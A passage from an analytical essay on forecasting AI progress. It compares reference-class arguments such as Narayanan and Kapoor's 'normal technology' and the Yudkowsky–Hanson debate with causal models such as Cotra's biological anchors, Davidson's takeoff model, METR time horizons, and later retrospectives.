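Narayanan and Kapoor have developed their comparison further than anyone else in the table. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to transform the economy as electricity did, over decades, with people and institutions in control throughout. They contrast this with treating AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent entity. They offer their account as the median outcome but give no probabilities for it.

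Their argument divides progress into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is one person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes in firms, laws and habits. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in methods need not produce a sudden change in the economy.

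Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. They draw on the economic historian Paul David, who found that the productivity benefits of electric power took decades to appear in full. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, dynamos were widespread, but the gains did not show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them, and they could learn how to do this only by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor say that computers and the internet also took several decades.

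Three cases would be thin support for a forecast about AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why AI in particular should spread slowly. One is safety. They had earlier catalogued about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during development the tool had been "predicting" sepsis partly from the treatment for it.

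Another reason is that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. An AI system would have to learn it on the job, sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm, and privacy rules limit how much firms can share. Where mistakes have serious consequences, this learning has to be slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them practise on the roads at will. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies will not allow anyone to scale up quickly.

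They also warn against inferring fast adoption from headline figures. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But computers were expensive, and most people used AI so little that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, so they are better evidence about how to measure adoption than about how much AI people use today.

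The essay therefore takes an inside view as well as an outside one. Narayanan's slides for a talk, in *AI as Normal Technology*, describe the approach as applying diffusion-of-innovations theory to AI, and a theory of diffusion is an informal causal model. The essay uses history to suggest its conclusion and causal claims to explain why AI should repeat that history. This is a better argument than a bare comparison because critics can check whether each cause still applies.

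Slow human adaptation is the cause most open to doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. But a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, could do some of the adapting itself, by rewriting a firm's software, interviewing its staff about how they work and passing what it learned to every other copy. Clinical trials and court cases would still take time, and people might still refuse to hand over the work. The history of electricity can't easily show how much of the 40-year delay came from limits of that sort and how much from a shortage of people who knew how to reorganise a factory, since no earlier technology could supply that expertise by itself.

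The comparison also works less well for catastrophe than for productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. If a system could do serious harm while its developer was still building or testing it, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would give no protection against that harm.

Critics have objected to the name too. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer* reads the view as allowing gradual progress, over a few decades, to systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and finds "normal" the wrong word for that. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. Perhaps so, but the wish is no evidence about how fast AI will spread. (Narayanan and Kapoor have since published a joint statement with the authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.)

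### Yudkowsky and Hanson on analogy

Yudkowsky and Hanson had been arguing about whether AI has a reference class since at least 2005. That October, Yudkowsky wrote on a futurist mailing list that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive. He thought an outside view worked when a forecaster could look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing, as Kahneman's colleague could with curriculum teams. If the class isn't obvious, he argued, a forecaster who already has an answer in mind will choose a class that gives it. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that one can do statistics on any set of cases. For AI, he suggested collecting predictions made by people who insisted that nothing similar had ever happened, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky thought this class was biased from the start, and asked why Hanson didn't use predictions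 by people whose names end in N instead.

Yudkowsky did accept the experiments behind the outside view. In one from his 2010 post, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early, which is when they said they had finished similar work in the past. Yudkowsky compared forecasting such tasks from past ones to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls, because the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other and the same sort of causes operate in all of them.

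Statisticians call cases *exchangeable* for a forecaster if swapping them would not change any of the forecaster's probabilities. One student's essay is roughly exchangeable with another's, but farming, industry and self-improving AI are not exchangeable, because anyone who knows which is which will expect different things from them. A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, proposed exchangeability as the real justification for taking an outside view, and added that neither view seemed justified for rare and complicated events.

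In that essay Yudkowsky argued that resemblance proves nothing without a reason for it. A computer chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to show that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. Two things that share one property may not share another, and when one property does predict another, people usually know something about the mechanism that links them. This matters for forecasting because, as a commenter on *Outside View as the Main Debiasing Technique* argued, one needs an inside-view model to put an object into a class at all, so every outside view contains an inside view.

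Hanson disliked the contrast between surface and depth. Every comparison keeps some details and drops others, and he thought it was more useful to ask which details suit the purpose. A hammer's texture and colour matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall, though they don't affect how hard it is to carry. He argued that research on innovation and economic growth had found the features that matter for the arrival of machine minds, and that the earlier transitions were similar to it in those features. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about "optimization", the power of a process to hit a small target among many possibilities.

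Hanson preferred his own concepts mainly because other people had tested them. Commenting on *Whence Your Abstractions*, he said that thousands of researchers had vetted the ideas of growth economics over decades by trying to use them on other systems, while few people had tried to use Yudkowsky's. In *Vet Abstractions*, he later called this lack of testing his main criticism of discussions of AI risk, and suggested ways to test a concept, such as trying it on known examples or checking whether it agrees with related concepts about the same things. He reasoned similarly about priorities in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he argued that most problems are best left until they take a substantial form, so people who want to work on AI risk early have to argue that it is an exception.

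By 2010 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Hanson said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that he had never wanted a single projection from past growth to settle the argument. Yudkowsky accepted that this was usually true of Hanson, but objected to the suggestion that people who look for reasons why AI is different are showing off their inside knowledge. He proposed listing the past events without their labels and asking how much we can learn from them about the future one. He thought that, by this test, the invention of farming tells us little about self-improving AI.

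### Testing both positions

Yudkowsky is right that the choice of reference class depends on beliefs about causes. Even when two people agree on the class, they can draw different forecasts from it. In the comments on his 2010 post, Hanson said that the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was the record of past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why we shouldn't instead plot how contacts grew more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend the line to very peaceful aliens. One forecaster would use the average and the other the trend, and choosing between them depends on why the contacts became more peaceful.

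It doesn't follow that people reason well about causes, and the 2008 essay contains an example that has held up badly. Its main case of a worthless analogy was the hope that a neural network would think because it resembled a brain. Its author compared this to building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk. He also said that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without referring to brains, how their algorithm would produce intelligence. The leading AI systems are now neural networks, and their developers built them without a full explanation of that kind. A later commenter on the essay remarks that the passage "has aged poorly".

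Part of his point still holds. The neural networks of the 1980s resembled brains about as much as today's do but achieved far less, so resemblance was not enough. The improvement came from computing power, data and better training. But people who treated the resemblance as a clue worth following did better than those who dismissed it because they saw no mechanism behind it, and Hanson's warning about untested causal reasoning fits this case well.

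A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008) gives similar examples from computing, arguing that people who followed the graph of Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) planned better than those with causal stories about why progress would be faster or slower. The commenter names only a few failed ventures, and following a graph means extending a trend rather than using a reference class. Still, the examples support a preference for simple methods with a track record.

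Hanson's standard also has a gap, because a concept can pass every test in familiar conditions and fail in new ones. During their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His own forecast also goes beyond what economists have tested. They have tried their growth models mostly on modern economies, but he compares the growth of those economies with that of bands of hunters and of animal brains. A commenter on *Vet Abstractions* adds that respected experts vetted medicine for centuries and still got most of it wrong until they began checking it against experiments.

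The two standards can work together. In a good reference class for AI, the causes that produced the past outcomes would also apply to AI, and someone would have tested the account of those causes elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor's class meets both standards fairly well for the next several years of adoption, because the people and institutions that have to adapt are the same kind as before. It meets them less well the more of the adapting AI does itself. The forecast of an abrupt takeoff through self-improvement relies on a mechanism specific to AI, as Yudkowsky wanted, but no past case has tested that mechanism. Taw's class does poorly on both standards, because a prophecy of the Second Coming and a forecast about AI have little in common except the size of the change they predict.

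### Weighting several classes

A forecaster who can't choose one class can use several. The simplest way is to take the probability from each, multiply it by a weight for how relevant the class seems, and add the results. Suppose the question is whether world output will ever double within a single year before 2100. For illustration, say that general-purpose technologies suggest 1 percent, growth transitions 50 percent, and beliefs in a new world 0 percent. With weights of 70, 20 and 10 percent:

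0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.10 × 0% = 10.7%

Nearly all of the estimate comes from the growth transitions. If their weight falls to 5 percent and general-purpose technologies take up the difference, the estimate drops to about 3.4 percent. If their weight rises to 40 percent, the estimate becomes 20.5 percent. The weights matter far more than whether the figure for general-purpose technologies is 1 percent or 2. Choosing the weights means judging which past cases share AI's causes, which raises the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson again.

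Weighting reference classes is still better than playing reference class tennis. It stops a forecaster from treating one favoured class as all the evidence, and it shows which weights an extreme forecast requires. With these figures, anyone who wants an answer below 2 percent has to cut the weight on growth transitions to about 2 percent, and should be able to explain why they give Hanson's comparison so little weight.

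Forecasters can also revise the weights as evidence comes in, by multiplying each weight by the probability its class implied for what happened, then rescaling the weights to add up to 100 percent. If two classes start with equal weight, and one implied a 60 percent chance of an event that then occurred while the other implied 20 percent, their weights become 75 and 25 percent. Forecasters need evidence from before human-level AI arrives, because after that the forecast is no longer needed. Many smaller questions can provide it, such as how many working hours involve AI in a given year or how long hospitals take to approve a new system. Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology.

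Correct predictions justify giving a reference class more weight only on questions with similar causes. If the history of electricity correctly predicts how slowly hospitals adopt AI, forecasters have reason to trust it more about law firms and factories, but little reason to trust it more about whether people could control a machine more capable than they are, because electricity never posed that problem.

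## The case for causal models of AI progress

Whether a past pattern will carry over to AI depends on what produced it, and a causal model is an attempt to describe that. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued for such models using the example of the first nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in December 1942. The team built a pile of uranium and graphite and inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. They then pulled one rod out in stages, and after each pull the neutron count climbed and levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

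Fermi knew that the neutron count would not level off again after the last pull, because he understood k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier pulls would have predicted another plateau. The count levels off if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, and the last pull brought k to 1.0006. Growth was slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late. Without those late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

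Yudkowsky used k as a label for the return an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, not as a claim that AI behaves like uranium. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, k is below 1 and progress fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually, which is roughly the future he attributed to Hanson. If k is far above 1 and the AI can quickly turn its gains into further improvements, by rewriting its own software rather than waiting for new chip factories, it soon far surpasses people. He admitted that nobody understood thinking machines well enough to calculate k as Fermi had.

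### Why causes matter when the process is new

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart on which Moore's law continued at its usual pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because engineers improve chips, and faster engineers should improve them faster. Suppose researchers run on computers, and computers double in speed for every 18 months of work the researchers experience. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, the one after that 4.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky didn't believe the 36-month figure, since physical limits would intervene, but he thought the calculation showed that progress would accelerate.

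Yudkowsky drew on an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose. When the US central bank accepted more inflation to cut unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasting the effects of a new policy requires a model of what people want and what they can do, because these stay the same when the policy changes. Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to growth, arguing that human brains of almost constant design produced all the technological progress on record, and that AI would change the design of the minds doing the work.

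Hanson's objection that untested concepts are easy to invent still applies. Yudkowsky answered that a causal model has to fit many known facts at once. Computing power has grown exponentially. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, with no obvious acceleration in how fast the world changes. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. A forecaster playing reference class tennis picks one of these curves, but all of them are true, and a good model should explain why they differ.

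A model that has to fit several facts can also fail. Suppose someone argues that self-improving AI will stall because better chips become steeply harder to design. If the difficulty rises that steeply, human engineers working at constant speed should not have managed Moore's law either. (Intel also spent exponentially more on research over the same period, so there is room to argue about how steep the difficulty is.)

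Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that much can go wrong when they depend on quantities nobody observes directly. Hanson told him, in a comment on a draft, that it is usually impossible to build a model without neglecting something important. People also disagree about which causes are obvious. But Yudkowsky said he knew how to make progress on that kind of disagreement, by checking each supposed cause against the evidence, whereas he did not know what to do when two people chose different reference classes. This contrast is a little overstated, since evidence can also shift the weights on reference classes. Still, it is easier to see what evidence would count when people disagree about how much faster a programmer works with AI than when they disagree about whether AI resembles farming.

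The AI Futures Project gives more practical reasons for building models. Without one, its members would weigh dozens of considerations in their heads, where nobody else could inspect the result. Writing a model forces them to put a number on each consideration, and a reader who disagrees with a number can change it on the group's website and see how the forecast date changes. Modelling can also change the group's own views. Rebuilding the model in 2025 pushed back its median forecast for fully automated coding by three to five years, more because of better modelling than new data. Kokotajlo says that the result clashes with his intuition, but that he mostly goes with the model. He doesn't trust it much, but he trusts no other single method more.

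The group also looked at a simpler forecast that ignores causes. At the end of 2025, leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. If that continued, their revenue would match the present world economy, at about $100 trillion, around the end of 2031. The group gives this forecast some weight. But every earlier industry that grew so quickly eventually levelled off, and estimating when this one will requires looking beyond the trend to what the revenue depends on.

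### Biological anchors

The best-known causal model of the early 2020s came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, how much developers could afford in each future year, and when they could first afford enough to train one. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 of them.

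Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra took guesses from biology. She asked what it would be for researchers who had only the methods of 2020 and a few years to experiment with them. Her six hypotheses, with the weight she gave each, were:

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about 1,000 times the computation in a human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
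| Short horizon | A network that performs about ten times as much computation per second as the brain, learning from examples about half a minute long | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network that runs like a brain but has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same network as for the short horizon, with examples about nine hours long | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
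| Long horizon | The same network, with examples about a year long | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution needed | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime figure starts from a guess that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second. A person takes about a billion seconds to reach peak productivity, which brings the total to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold because AI systems learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, was trained on about ten thousand lifetimes of experience. A further adjustment brought the median to 10^28 FLOP. AlphaStar used 10^23 FLOP and cost about a million dollars to train, and if that were enough for transformative AI,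 some company would probably have built it already.

For evolution, she assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm. About 10^21 such animals, each performing 10^4 FLOP a second, would perform 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

The three horizon hypotheses carried most of the weight. They use the formula:

training computation = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs in each second of its experience, which Cotra put at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. N is the number of examples the model must learn from, which grows with the model's size. H is the horizon length, in seconds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains this as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. With a horizon of 32 seconds and about 3 × 10^13 examples, the total is 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13, or roughly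 10^31 FLOP.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Someone training a model to write grammatical English can judge it almost word by word. If the model must learn to pick up new skills over months, each example might also last months. But a short horizon is sometimes enough for a long task. A match of the video game *Dota* usually lasts about 20 minutes, and OpenAI's program learned to play it very well with a horizon of about two minutes.

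To turn these requirements into dates, Cotra forecast the growth of *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. It rises when developers spend more on training, when computation gets cheaper, and when new algorithms need less computation for the same result. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that developers can afford the required effective compute by that year. If one ignores the spread around each median, the lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses together account for 35 percent of the probability, and half of the medium-horizon hypothesis's share brings the total to 50 percent. So her median date is roughly when effective compute reaches 3 × 10^34 FLOP, between 11 and 12 factors of ten above GPT-3.

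Ajeya Cotra's report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander. When Cotra shared the draft, she warned that she had worked mostly on its structure and that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### Adding AI's effect on its own progress

Cotra's model leaves out AI that helps build better AI. Spending grows and algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, however capable the systems become, which is the mistake Yudkowsky saw in Kurzweil's chart. Davidson tried to correct this in 2023 with the Full Takeoff Model. He kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required and added an economy in which AI does a growing share of the work.

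*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the equations of a model that moves forward in small time steps. At each step, the size of the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. People, AI and capital then produce ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. More output means more money to invest in chips. Better hardware does more computation per dollar, and better software needs less computation for the same result. All of this enlarges the next training run, which lets AI do more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

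The tasks AI cannot yet do limit how fast the cycle turns. METR uses a strict version of this limit in its own, simpler model. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people must do the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f)

When AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes as AI takes over the last of the work, so a long period of modest help from AI could still be followed by a sudden change. Davidson's equations are less strict than this arithmetic and include a parameter for how far a surplus of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

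Davidson mainly wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. This is a narrower meaning of takeoff than the one used so far, because it ends at human level. His best guess was that the stronger AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the weaker one, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. He then built up the answer in stages:

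- If people raise effective compute by half an order of magnitude a year, four orders of magnitude take 8 years.
- A more careful treatment of investment, which includes bottlenecks that the simple sum leaves out, lengthens this to 12 years.
- When AI also contributes to research and to the economy, the time falls to 5 years.
- Drawing the uncertain inputs at random many times over gives a median of about 3 years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 10 months and a 10 percent chance of more than 12 years.

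The contribution of AI cuts the time by more than half, and nobody could have read that off the past growth of effective compute. It also brought the median date for full automation forward from 2053 to 2043, with help from higher limits on spending, even though the requirement had not changed. (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different results, a date of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years.)

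The model also links timelines to takeoff. If human-level AI needs little computation, it arrives early, while the largest training runs still use only a small part of the world's chips. Developers can then cross the remaining gap quickly by using more of those chips. A forecaster who estimated the two separately would miss this connection.

Davidson's model leaves out several things that could slow AI progress, including shortages of training data and delays between developing a system and putting it to use. It can estimate when AI could automate 30 percent of research, but not when AI might learn to deceive people, so it helps with only part of a forecast of catastrophe.

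Epoch AI's GATE model, from 2025, is similar. It sets the requirement for human-level AI as Cotra did and divides research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. It also models the effects on the wider economy, where the output AI adds can pay for more chips and research. METR points out that neither its own model nor the AI Futures Project's includes this economic feedback. With its median settings, GATE gives a date of 2034.

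### From task length to self-improvement

By 2025, AI systems were doing real software work, which gave forecasters more direct evidence than comparisons with the brain. METR measures how long a task these systems can manage. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to the time people needed. The system's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, or 80 percent of the time in a stricter version. A two-hour horizon means that the system has even odds of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

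The AI Futures Model uses this measure in place of Cotra's anchors. It estimates the horizon an AI would need to replace all of a company's programmers, and the effective compute needed to reach that horizon if the past relationship between compute and horizon continues. As in Davidson's model, the growth of effective compute depends on chips, human researchers and the help that AI gives them.

The horizon may not keep growing at a steady exponential rate. Suppose it is 8 hours now and the automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, which is eight doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, the coder arrives in 32 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the coder arrives in about 23 months, and the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months. The AI Futures Project thinks some acceleration of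 this kind is likely, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

Kokotajlo calls the horizon the best single source of evidence available but is nervous about relying on it. Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. The people timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those timed on the shorter ones. Because of the way METR fits its curve, a system that gets better at some tasks can occasionally end up with a shorter measured horizon. Longer tasks also cost much more to create and time, so the measurements may stop just when they matter most. He would rather extrapolate from a record of how much AI speeds up programmers, if there were a good one.

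The model's next stage after the automated coder concerns *research taste*, the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from their results. Automated coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, but its chip supply still limits how many it can run. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The next milestone is an AI whose taste matches that of the best human researcher, which would make human AI researchers unnecessary. From then on, the speed of progress depends largely on how well AI improves its own taste.

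In simplified form, let S be the efficiency of AI software. Its growth rate is:

growth rate of S = c × (research effort) / S^β

Here c is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Now suppose that AI does all the research, that the supply of chips is fixed, and that each doubling of S brings m doublings of research taste. Research effort then grows in proportion to S^m, so:

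growth rate of S = c × S^(m − β)

If m is greater than β, better software improves taste faster than ideas run out, and each doubling of S takes less time than the last. If m is smaller than β, each doubling takes more time. With β = 1 and m = 1.2, every doubling takes about 87 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, though physical limits would end the process before then. With m = 0.8, every doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before.

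This equation has the same form as Roodman's for the world economy, with m − β in place of his B. He found his exponent by fitting a curve to twelve thousand years of output, but the fit doesn't explain why growth sped up or show whether it would do so again. Here the exponent is the difference between two quantities that researchers can study separately. The AI Futures Project estimates the growth of taste partly from how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical researchers do, and partly from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. These are rough proxies, but they are evidence about AI, and researchers can improve either one without redoing the rest.

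With Lifland's settings, improvements in taste alone probably wouldn't make each doubling of research speed faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, though the doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. Takeoff can still be quick, because companies keep adding chips and coding keeps getting more efficient. The median simulation took about five years to get from the automated coder to superintelligence.

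### How biological anchors fared

Enough time has passed to check some of Cotra's inputs. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, Alexander draws on a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 between the forecasts and Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, and it grew about 10.7 times. Physical computation alone grew as fast as they had expected effective compute to grow, and better algorithms multiplied that by another 3.0 each year, where they had expected 1.3. (Other calculations for Davidson's model put the expected rate at about 2.5 and the actual one at about 12, which would make the error larger.)

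A simplified case shows how much this matters. Take a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, close to the distance between GPT-3 and Cotra's median requirement, and suppose that growth is steady:

years to close the gap = 12 / log10(yearly growth)

With growth of 3.6 times a year from 2020, the gap closes in about 22 years, or by 2042. With growth of 10.7 times a year, it closes in about 12 years, or by 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because her model also limited spending to a share of national output, which slows growth in later decades.

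The error in the algorithmic figure accounts for nearly all of the ten-year difference. Dividing the expected total growth of 3.6 times a year by the 1.3 expected from algorithms leaves about 2.8 for physical computation. Replacing only the 1.3 with the corrected figure of 3.0 gives growth of 8.4 times a year, which closes the gap in 13 years.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of that input. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had compared six image-recognition systems and found that the best one in 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had in 2012 to do equally well, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but not yet at transformative AI. Later research suggested that she should have raised it instead, because algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet,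 where people have already found most of the improvements. Even without her adjustment, the study would have given 18 years in the simplified case. She wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

### What the critics got right

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, pointed to this weakness early on. In Alexander's account, the main complaint was that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since almost any method would eventually produce AI with enough computing power. This objection has mattered little so far. But Nostalgebraist also observed that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image recognition, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". The general point that a model with many parts can depend on one or two rough guesses proved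 correct.

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to the idea that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's computing power, which he rejected in the same 2013 paper that called for causal models. He thought brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to how much a program would need. He also doubted that algorithmic progress only reduces the amount of computation needed. Some discoveries, he thought, make possible what no amount of computing power could have achieved before, just as engineers could build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900.

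One of Yudkowsky's examples, which appears in *Bio Anchors*, a page of extracts from Alexander's 2022 review, concerns AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional at Go in 2016. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.3 a year, they cut it by a factor of about 14 over ten years. So a researcher in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power. Yudkowsky thought this absurd, because in 2006 people were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. The example is a good one, but part of the absurdity comes from the low rate. At 3.0 a year, the ten-year factor is about 59,000, and it is much less obvious what a researcher in 2006 could have done with that much more computing power.

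Alexander argues that the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind has not occurred since 2020. Companies have mostly scaled up neural networks, and progress has been fairly smooth. The largest break from this trend came around 2024, when developers began letting models use much more computation to answer a question, and time horizons started to grow faster. Yudkowsky did better on timing. He expected AI well before 2050, either because existing methods would work sooner than Cotra thought or because so many people would be looking for better ones. The first reason looks more likely so far.

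The anchors remain untested, since nobody has trained a transformative AI. Alexander thinks the choice among them hardly matters over a distance of 12 orders of magnitude. He is right about small differences, since at the rate Cotra expected, raising the requirement a thousandfold delays the date by about five years. But her short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart, which amounts to nearly 13 years, more than the total effect of the error in growth. Her median held up because she spread her weights around a middle value that still looks plausible, and Alexander admits that this could have been luck.

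### Whether the episode counts for or against such models

On balance, the episode supports building causal models, but it also suggests caution about acting on the dates they produce. Cotra was right that developers would get better AI mainly by using more effective compute, and she was fairly accurate about how much they would spend. She had also written down the assumption that failed, so Crox could replace it with a measurement and keep the rest of the model. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's version gives a date of about 2030. A critic who only had a feeling in 2020 that AI was a long way off would have had no explicit assumption to correct.

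The correction supports the model less than it seems to. Alexander counts it in the model's favour that 2030 matches what informed people now expect, but those people could be wrong, and many of them formed their expectations with the help of models like this one. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2040, the corrected version will have been wrong too. The data do confirm the growth rate, but anyone could have extended that trend without a theory of how much computation a brain uses.

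The original forecast also misled people who relied on it in the years when it was most influential. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the one Alexander treats as the current median. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of the method but defended it as a way of setting limits on the date. That is a reasonable use for it, but the early limit was too tight. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that this was because Cotra had given each of her hypotheses a wide range but had entered single values for the rates at which computation got cheaper and algorithms improved. In the simplified case, letting the algorithmic rate range from 1.3 to 3.0 would have spread the date over nine years, even with no uncertainty about the brain.

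It is fair to compare Cotra's causal model with other forecasts from the same period. Davidson's semi-informative priors, which deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, gave a probability of 8 percent by 2036. Cotra's model gave more than 10 percent by 2031. The two forecasts defined their targets differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, Cotra's model was closer to what forecasters now believe, even with its largest error uncorrected.

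None of this tests what Davidson and the AI Futures Project added. Crox corrected the growth of effective compute, which was already in Cotra's model, and by 2025 AI's help with research had barely begun to affect that growth. METR considered running its simpler model on older data to see whether it would have predicted the present, but concluded that this probably wouldn't work. AI did very little AI research before 2025, so data from those years show almost none of the effect the model is meant to predict.

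## Why causal models disagree, and how far they share errors

Causal models of AI progress give dates that differ by 15 years or more. GATE's median settings give 2034, Davidson's model with corrected inputs gives about 2030, and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that AI would not be able to do all remote work until about 2045. Some of this spread exists because forecasters are predicting different milestones, not because they disagree. The rest comes from the inputs and equations they choose and the adjustments they make to the results.

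### Different targets

Changing the target can shift a forecast by decades, even within a single survey. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some of their 2,778 respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do so for every *occupation*. The forecast was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, which the survey called the full automation of labour. They asked both groups to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether employers would adopt it.

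An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every job by the time they can do every task. But the researchers put the date for jobs 69 years later. The wording of the questions must explain much of that gap, so it is poor evidence about how long employers would take to adopt human-level AI. Researchers also gave later dates when asked how likely a milestone was by a certain year than when asked for the year by which it would reach a certain probability.

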